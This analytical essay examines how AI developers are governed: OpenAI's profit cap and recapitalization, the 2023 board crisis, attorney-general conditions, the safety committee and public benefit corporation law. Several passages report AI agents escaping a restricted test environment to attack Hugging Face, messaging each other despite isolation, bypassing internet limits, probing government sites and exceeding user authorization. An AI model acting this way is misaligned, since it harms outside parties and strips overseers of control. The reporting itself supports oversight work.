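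A promise this large is cheap to make while the windfall is unlikely. If a firm has a 1% chance of ever earning the windfall, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost of the promise at about $649 million in today's terms, roughly 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They argue that the low expected cost also makes the clause legal, because American courts judge a company's decision by what its managers could expect when they made it. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and later became worth billions.

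Some critics would rather have governments tax windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a tax might be better overall, but a windfall clause needs only one firm's consent and can send money across borders. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a middle way, since taxes alone may not be enough. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that firms would use loopholes and strategic accounting to get round the clause.

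The clause would also make capabilities work slightly cheaper for exactly the firms with the most powerful AI, which is a problem for a funder concerned with capabilities. In the 20% bracket, a firm that spends an extra $1 billion on computing, and deducts it from that year's profit, cuts its donation by $200 million. One advantage over OpenAI's cap is that raising more capital doesn't put more investors ahead of the beneficiaries. No leading developer is known to have adopted the clause.

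### How investors got rid of the cap

In *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI’s Future Profits*, Holmes, Drew and Koehn reported that some investors hoped Microsoft would give up its claim to a large share of OpenAI's future profits, because the claim made newer investors' stakes less valuable. Microsoft could veto any change to that claim and had shown no wish to agree to one. In December 2024 OpenAI said that its board was planning a new structure, and Fortune (2024) observed that the old one was getting in the way of raising more money.

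Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* says that investors in two funding rounds could reportedly demand back $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain dates. This clawback clause favoured commercial investors and covered nearly 900 times what Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all, but that it would remove the cap on investor returns. Altman explained in a letter, *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025), that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but that there were now many strong companies, so OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati reported in *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means* that shareholders would swap their profit-sharing units for conventional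 stock.

Altman's reason is only partly convincing. If competition made enormous profits unlikely, a cap of 100 times their investment would have cost investors very little, and OpenAI could have kept it. But later investors had lower caps, which a merely very successful company might reach, and the capped units were complicated and didn't fit easily with a stock market listing. Investors therefore had good reasons to want ordinary shares even if they didn't expect enormous profits.

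A funding condition from SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, determined when OpenAI had to restructure. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that SoftBank approved $22.5 billion on condition that OpenAI finish restructuring. OpenAI did so on 28 October 2025. Sherwood News noted that missing the year-end deadline could have cost OpenAI about $20 billion from SoftBank and badly damaged its partnership with Microsoft.

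Microsoft, which held the veto, received about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to Fortune (2025). The deal also lifted long-standing limits on how OpenAI could raise capital. Everyone who stood to gain from removing the cap had contractual bargaining power, while the public, which was supposed to benefit from returns above the cap, had to rely on the nonprofit's board and two state attorneys general.

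### What the nonprofit received

In the recapitalization, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Current and former employees and other investors held 47%. OpenAI's *Our structure* values the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which is 26% of that month's $500 billion valuation, reported by Fortune (2025) from a sale of existing shares. Prices in such sales can differ from those a company gets when it raises new money.

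The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That requires average growth of about 17% a year. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets, though OpenAI says only that the addition would be "significant". If the price passed that level in year ten but fell back below it by year 15, the Foundation would apparently get no extra shares.

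Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, presented the deal as a success for the nonprofit, which he chairs, saying it had become one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations ever. The nonprofit promised to spend $25 billion, initially on health research and on technical ways to make society more resilient to AI. OpenAI says that the board took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. It doesn't appear to have published the advisers' valuation of what the nonprofit gave up.

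The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit gave up far more than it got. He quotes Brockman's old prediction that if OpenAI succeeded, it would return "all but a fraction" of the value to the world. He also cites the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the investors' caps added up to about $272 billion. The following comparison of the two arrangements assumes that investors would receive that sum first and the nonprofit would take the rest. It leaves out the warrant and any later dilution.

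| Total value eventually shared out | Nonprofit's old residue | 26% stake |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $200B | $0 | $52B |
| $368B | $96B | $96B |
| $500B | $228B | $130B |
| $1T | $728B | $260B |
| $10T | $9.7T | $2.6T |

The new stake is worth more to the nonprofit than the old residue if OpenAI ends up distributing less than about $368 billion, and worth less above that. Uncertainty about the total favours the residue. If a $500 billion valuation reflects an even chance of $1 trillion or nothing, the residue is worth $364 billion on average and the stake is still worth $130 billion.

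Defenders of the deal can reply that the $272 billion would have grown. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and even a cap of three times the investment would have put another $366 billion ahead of the nonprofit for that round alone. Investors might also have refused to fund a capped company on this scale, or demanded their earlier money back. If OpenAI had then run out of cash, the residue left for the nonprofit would have been worth very little.

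This is a strong reply, but it leaves out the nonprofit's bargaining power. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI, so the deal needed its board's approval, yet it received a slightly smaller percentage than Microsoft.

Zvi also repeats an estimate, drawn from work by the economist Anton Korinek, that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide. These figures are too speculative to set a price, and one company would capture only part of that value. But OpenAI said in 2019 that success would create "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and staff. If that forecast is right, the nonprofit sold its claim for much too little. If OpenAI becomes only a large and profitable technology company, 26% was a reasonable price, and possibly a good one.

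### The stake since then

The Foundation's first tax filing after the deal, which the New York Times obtained, put its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the breakdown as $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. In early 2026 OpenAI said a new funding round had raised the value of the stake to more than $180 billion. When the round closed at the end of March, OpenAI (2026) announced a valuation of $852 billion.

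The valuation rose again in November, to $1.25 trillion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that OpenAI first sought $1.4 trillion but scaled back when AI shares fell. The Foundation's current percentage isn't public. If the March and November investors diluted it in proportion to the money they committed, it has fallen from 26% to about 22%, worth roughly $275 billion. New shares for employees would lower the percentage. It would be higher without Amazon's $35 billion, which the estimate counts but which depends on a stock market listing or a technical milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

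Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received whatever returns were left only after an extraordinary success. It now gains whenever the share price rises, and the value of almost everything it owns depends on one AI developer. Good Ventures has a similar conflict of interest, though its stake is much smaller.

The Foundation has given away very little of this wealth so far. In 2025 it granted about $41 million to more than 200 organizations. In December 2026 TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. It is not a private foundation, so it doesn't have to meet the usual 5% minimum payout, which would be more than $8 billion a year on assets of $167 billion.

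## A charity in control of a company: OpenAI

Until October 2025, the OpenAI nonprofit controlled the company and had a claim on the largest profits. It then exchanged the claim for shares but kept much of its control. Control matters more than a distant share of profits to anyone who wants a developer to be careful, because a board can stop a product or dismiss a chief executive long before there is any profit to divide.

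### The chain of control from 2019

The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., ran OpenAI LP through a wholly owned company, and investors could not elect or remove anyone. OpenAI added more companies as it grew, but the nonprofit's board controlled them all. A majority of the board could turn down a deal, hold back a model or dismiss the chief executive.

The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's agreement with investors put this mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

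This structure was weak in practice because the nonprofit's directors worked part-time and learned about the company mostly from the managers they were supposed to supervise. The company also held almost everything of value, and it depended on investors for money and on Microsoft for computing power.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner. Three directors had left earlier that year and the board had not replaced them. The vacancies affected the outcome, because four votes were a majority on a board of six but would not have been on a board of nine.

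On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. In their announcement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and two days later replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch.

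Investors pressed for Altman's return, and some looked into suing. Staff were about to sell some of their units to outside investors at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

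Late on 21 November, about five days after the board dismissed Altman, the two sides agreed that he would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Sutskever left the company in May 2024.

The board was able to use its legal power to fire Altman. Four directors had enough votes, and no court reversed the decision. Altman could return only with the board's agreement, which gave the directors leverage. They kept one of the four on the board, kept Altman and Brockman off it for the time being, and secured an outside investigation.

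But the board could not keep the company together without Altman. OpenAI's staff could find work elsewhere within days. Microsoft supplied the computing power and already had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so it could have hired the staff and continued the work. If the directors had held out, they might have controlled a company with few employees left. The staff had money at stake, but many of them also liked Altman, and nobody had given them a good reason for his dismissal.

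### Whether better preparation would have changed the result

Another explanation is that the structure was sound and the directors handled the dismissal badly. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the board had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning the company's main stakeholders, and without letting Altman respond, and that they had not expected to destabilize the company. Altman then rejoined the board. The summary is not neutral evidence, because OpenAI did not publish the full report and the board that hired WilmerHale was formed as part of Altman's return.

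Sutskever, who had prepared a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the outside directors, later supported some of these criticisms, testifying in Musk's lawsuit that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. Toner has defended the secrecy, saying that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had learned of the plan. That may explain why the directors didn't warn Microsoft beforehand, but not why they had so little to tell the staff afterwards.

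Better preparation would probably have helped. A detailed explanation on the first day might have persuaded some employees to wait, and a successor who was sure to stay might have persuaded more. But preparation would not have removed Microsoft's offer or the staff's financial interest in a quick settlement. The episode is an imperfect test of whether a charity can put safety ahead of profit, because WilmerHale found that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's public account also centres on honesty. The staff might have reacted differently if the board had dismissed a chief executive for releasing a dangerous model.

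### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for a public benefit corporation to run the business. The nonprofit would own shares and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that this first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the company.

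The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the plan in court, so opponents aimed much of their campaign at them. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had authority because OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware charity, and Rob Bonta of California had authority because it holds charitable assets in his state. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect those assets. Twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's case arguing that nonprofit control was central to OpenAI's mission. Later that month *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter from former staff, legal scholars and AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, urged both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in charge.

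On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two offices. Ten days later, having already conceded the main point, the company told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

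The announcement did not specify what control would mean. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, warned that the nonprofit could go from managing the company directly to having little more than a shareholder's power to choose directors. She was also concerned about duties, because a public benefit corporation, unlike the old company, would not have to put the mission first. The attorneys general spent the next five months negotiating over these points. They had some leverage because SoftBank's money depended on finishing the restructuring by the end of the year, and a lawsuit could have delayed it.

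### What the attorneys general required

California's Attorney General and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025). The next day, Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection with much the same terms.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds special shares called Class N. As long as it does, only its board can appoint the company's directors. The Foundation's board can also remove directors, although the memorandum describes only the power to appoint as "sole". The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell major assets, issue more Class N shares or, with limited exceptions, create other shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation's board can also decide to give up the Class N shares. Nearly all of its members also sit on the company's board.

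The attorneys general allowed most of this overlap. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee may not serve on the company's board, and at least one more Foundation director had to be off that board by late October 2026. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, some of it given by the company's chief compliance officer. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

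The condition closest to a safety funder's concerns is in the company's charter. When directors decide on "safety and security issues", they must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. On other matters they can balance the two. OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security issues. The rule clearly covers a decision to release a model with dangerous cyber skills, but it might not cover a decision to spend another $10 billion on training a larger model, even if that model later turns out to be dangerous. The memorandum does not limit how much OpenAI spends on capabilities work.

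OpenAI had set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was one of its four leaders, and it could only make recommendations to the board (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*). OpenAI made the committee independent that September, and Altman left it (The Verge Today, *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*). Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum doesn't expressly mention stopping a training run, but the committee's remit covers how the company develops and releases models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, can attend every meeting of the company's board.

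The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new company mission, a material cut in the rights of Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice must include all material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The notice period gives the attorney general time to go to court, but no veto. Senior company managers must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee twice a year.

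### Who can enforce the conditions

Only the Foundation and the California attorney general are parties to the memorandum, so if the company ignored a condition, California would have to require the Foundation to act or use the state's general powers over charities. A court in San Francisco hears disputes, and there is no fixed penalty for a breach. Both parties must consent in writing to end the memorandum. Delaware's attorney general can use her own powers over Delaware charities.

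| Condition | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints the company's directors | Foundation and the attorneys general | Company, with the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice to California |
| Only the mission counts on safety questions | Foundation, the attorneys general and possibly other shareholders | Company, by amending its charter, but this would breach the California agreement |
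| Committee's right to approve safety actions | Foundation under its contract with the company, and the attorneys general | Foundation and company, which must send material amendments to California |
| A second director outside the company's board | The attorneys general | Foundation, with the agreement of the attorneys general |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | California's attorney general, with a similar duty owed to Delaware | Foundation, with the attorney general's agreement |

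Several of these rules depend on the Foundation choosing to enforce them. If the committee refused to approve a release and the company went ahead, the Foundation could sue under their contract, but most of the directors who would authorize the lawsuit also sit on the company's board. The directors could instead reduce the committee's authority, as long as they gave the attorney general advance notice. A lawyer employed by OpenAI's operating company signed the California memorandum for the nonprofit, so the two organizations were hardly independent even during the negotiations.

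Other shareholders have little reason to enforce a rule that requires directors to ignore shareholders' profits. Donors and members of the public have no rights under the memorandum. The attorneys general are therefore the only outside enforcers with a clear reason to act, but they depend heavily on the company for information about its models.

Opinions of the deal differed when it closed. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Altman's dismissal is some evidence that it once tried, although the outcome supports Weissman's doubts. The *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the April letter, called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but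 a substantial improvement on the first plan. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news organization CalMatters asked how it would keep the Foundation independent.

### The committee's first year

The best public evidence about the committee is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay models, that it had caused other delays by requesting more data before a final review, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers from two advocacy groups, quotes this testimony in a detailed check of OpenAI's compliance. The testimony shows that the committee can affect a launch, but Kolter did not say which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI fixed in the meantime. A company can also accept a week's delay more easily than one that forces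 it to give up a product.

In the same trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may only have been speaking loosely. But the campaigners found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee, whose members are all part-time directors. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to staff and resources from the company at no charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree about what is reasonable. So if the committee is short of staff, the Foundation's directors could fix that.

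A serious failure followed in July. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their restricted environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain gives a chronology that suggests OpenAI had several chances to prevent this:

- In May staff noticed agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanging messages.
- On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
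- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

The mission-only rule arguably covered each of these decisions, since they were about safety and security. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee may have known and let the tests continue, which would count against its judgement. It seems more likely that nobody told it, since its members are part-time directors overseeing thousands of experiments. In that case the problem would be its access to information.

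### Who decided on the pauses

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had critical cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its own framework required.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, on its newest models for two weeks. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer and restarted on 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the tighter security caused significant costs and delays, and that new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI rated Astra as critical on 1 September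 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and announced the release two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, gives most of the decisions to management. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight". Altman announced the August pause as the company's own decision. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes him as saying "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety.

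In late September OpenAI paused training again. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed limits on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model, planned for release in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorized.

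| OpenAI's decision in 2026 | What is publicly known of the committee's part |
|---|---|
| Two delays, described in testimony in May | It formally requested them |
| Slowing Astra's development, 7 August | Nothing |
| Pausing reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | Nothing |
| Restarting the largest run, 28 August | Nothing |
| Releasing Astra, 3 September | It presumably approved, since it has the final say |
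| Pausing training again, late September | Nothing |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Nothing |

Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reports that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra's. The article, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. The committee could have pressed privately for any of the pauses. Managers may have shelved GPT-6.1 because they expected the committee to veto it. There is no public evidence that either happened.

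Management probably made these decisions, and the committee at most reviewed them. The decisions reflect well on the managers, but they are weak evidence that the charity controls the company, because a company with no charity above it could have done the same. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to pause. Its agents had gained administrator access to its own internal systems, and it could have lost customers if they had attacked another outside company. Stronger evidence would be a case in which management wanted to go ahead, the committee refused, and the company obeyed at great expense. The two delays that Kolter described might be small examples of this.

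The duty to stop is also easier to change than the committee's powers, because it comes from a policy that OpenAI wrote for itself. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, which allows penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of that policy. Not For Private Gain points out that the new framework omits the older one's commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level.

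### A second outsider on the board

When the campaigners wrote their September assessment, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not on the company's board. Two of the ten directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, had joined both boards in July, and both of their companies buy services from OpenAI. By the campaigners' count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. A charity that wanted to supervise a company closely would not normally choose so many of the company's customers and business partners, though these ties don't show that any of the directors puts profit first.

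On 9 September Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. The Foundation said he would attend meetings of the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so his appointment met the condition on a second outside director several weeks before the deadline. Christiano helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI. He also works for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has agreed to stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

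In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His subjective estimates of that risk were about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He also wrote that his joining was not an endorsement and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify. He thinks developers should slow down where necessary, so he is more likely than most directors to ask for a delay.

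He adds expertise and independence, but only one vote. His arrival brought the Foundation's board to 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. If all 11 vote and a majority decides, Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to vote with them to remove a company director. Replacing the chief executive against the company board's wishes would take longer than in 2023, because the Foundation would first have to replace enough of the company's directors.

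The practical pressures of 2023 would also be stronger now. Employees and investors hold ordinary shares in a far more valuable company. Fortune reported that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or AGI, whichever comes first, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. But Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as a cloud supplier, which makes OpenAI somewhat less dependent on it.

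### What a stock market listing would change

Vélez and Vince joined OpenAI's board while the company was considering a listing, perhaps in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In August the chief financial officer told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The company can sell the public shares that carry no vote on directors, and it would need the Foundation's approval to attach such a vote. The campaigners want OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing, and they want the Foundation to publish any approval it gives. If the listing plans included a material cut in the Class N rights, California would get its 21 days' notice.

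If OpenAI sold shares to the American public, outsiders would learn more about how the control works. A company that does this has to publish its charter, describe the main risks to investors and usually file its important contracts. OpenAI might have to disclose the contract that gives the committee its approval right, which could show how the company defines a safety decision. The requirement for independent directors might also become more important. The Foundation has all of the votes for directors, and American stock exchanges exempt a company from some of their rules on board independence if one shareholder has more than half.

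A listing would also let shareholders see each day, in the share price, how much a cautious decision had cost them. If halting a model cut 10% from a company worth $1.25 trillion, shareholders would lose $125 billion, including around $27 billion for the Foundation. The company's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' losses when deciding a safety question. On a plain reading, that includes the Foundation's loss, because it is a shareholder too. But a director who wanted to release the model could argue that the Foundation would have spent the $27 billion on its mission, and the memorandum doesn't clearly rule out that argument.

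## Public benefit corporations

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally weigh shareholders' profits against the company's stated purpose and may favor either. But OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' profits when they decide a safety question, because two attorneys general insisted on it.

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be soon. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had reached a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which would make it the world's most valuable PBC.

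### What directors must do

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Scientific and technological effects count, so a company could name progress in AI capabilities as its public benefit.

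The directors must then balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. The statute doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

Section 365 protects directors who make such a decision. A court will treat them as having met their duties to the company and its shareholders if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

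Owning stock in a public benefit corporation doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. Daniela Amodei, who chairs Anthropic's board, held about 241 million shares in September 2026, possibly including some stock options, according to Financial Express. At the listing price of $83, they were worth around $20 billion. She would still normally count as disinterested in a vote on delaying a product. OpenAI's stricter 2019 rules barred directors with a financial stake from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

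Directors who ignore the purpose altogether are also unlikely to owe damages. Many companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under Section 365, a director's failure to balance the required interests counts as neither if the director has no conflict of interest. A charter can reverse this rule, and an investor who cares about safety could ask for that before investing.

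At least every two years, the company must send shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement includes the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, the relevant facts, and an assessment of success. A developer could make publishing safety research its objective, count its papers, and report success in the same year that it trained a much more dangerous model. Unless the charter or bylaws require it, the company doesn't have to publish the statement or follow an outside standard. CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* points out that the law doesn't require an independent audit either. Some companies seek certification as B Corps from B Lab, a nonprofit, but this is separate from the legal form.

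### Why the form permits caution without requiring it

Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion can release a model now or delay it at a cost of $5 billion. The delay would remove a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so the delay saves them $1.5 billion on average and costs them $5 billion. It saves everyone else $10 billion on average.

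The directors of an ordinary Delaware company could probably still choose the delay. Courts rarely second-guess a board that connects its decision to long-term shareholder value, for example by pointing to the company's reputation. The directors would face more legal risk if they admitted that the delay was bad for shareholders even in the long run and that they chose it to benefit the public. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the directors of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, partly because they had openly put its community culture ahead of shareholder value.

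Directors of a public benefit corporation can delay a model's release and say openly that they did so for safety. They have the same legal protection if they release the model and explain that a delay would have cost shareholders $5 billion, provided they informed themselves about the danger.

OpenAI describes its own PBC as a company "required to advance its stated mission" and to consider all stakeholders, unlike a conventional corporation. This description is accurate but incomplete, because the standard duty also requires directors to consider shareholders' financial interests and sets no limit on how much weight they may give them.

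The mission-only rule in OpenAI's charter bars directors from making the second choice for the reason given. They would have to ignore the $5 billion and weigh the danger only against whatever good the model would do for humanity. Not For Private Gain's *November update* notes that the attorneys general defined safety and security issues to include every decision by members of the Safety and Security Committee. A shareholder might argue that a charter can't override the statute's three-way balance, and no court has ruled on this.

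### Two million dollars' worth of standing

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the company's shares between them. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The table shows these minimums at 2026 valuations.

| Company | Valuation | Holding needed to sue |
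|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Group, unlisted | $1.25T | About $25B |
| Anthropic in May, before listing | $965B | About $19B |
| Anthropic at its listing price | $1.5T | $2M |

At $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 Anthropic shares, or one part in 750,000 of the company. Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier to sue over the duty. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, whose stake Forbes put at no more than 0.8%, could not have met the 2% test alone, but now needs only a tiny part of that stake to sue.

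A safety funder could gain the right to sue by buying shares, which it would still own afterwards. Musk, by contrast, gave OpenAI $38 million without getting a clear right to sue. The funder should buy early, because a shareholder who sues on a company's behalf must generally have owned stock when the board made the disputed decision. A successful lawsuit might lower the share price, but a 10% fall would cost the funder only $200,000 on a $2 million holding.

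The people a public benefit corporation is supposed to benefit have no right to sue over its stated purpose. Under section 365, directors owe them no duty because of that purpose. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model might have an ordinary claim for the injury, but couldn't sue the board for neglecting the company's public benefit purpose. An employee who knows about a dangerous decision couldn't do so either, unless they hold enough stock.

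### The purposes in AI developers' charters

A shareholder who sues over the purpose has to rely on its wording. Anthropic's wording has changed since 2021, according to charters that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the state of Delaware (Willison, 2026). CNA quotes Anthropic's latest version, from May 2026, and OpenAI's, from October 2025. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* gives the purpose of xAI, Elon Musk's company, which chose to be a benefit corporation under Nevada law.

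| Company and date | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | To develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" |
| Anthropic, later charters including May 2026 | The same work, "for the long term benefit of humanity" |
| xAI, 2023 | To "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole" |
| OpenAI Group, October 2025 | To "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by doing or funding AI research |

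Anthropic's newer wording is somewhat better for safety. Holding back a useful model delays technological improvement, but the board can defend the decision as protecting humanity's long-term benefit. The change is small, though. Both versions make developing advanced AI part of the purpose, so if a shareholder sued to stop a large training run, Anthropic could answer that it was pursuing its chartered purpose. The shareholder's best argument would rest on the word "responsibly", which the quoted purpose doesn't define.

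OpenAI's purpose is about who benefits from AGI, and it too includes AI research as a means to that end. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University quoted by Fortune (2026), said it would be hard to hold the boards of the Foundation and the company accountable for safety because neither organization's mission explicitly mentions it.

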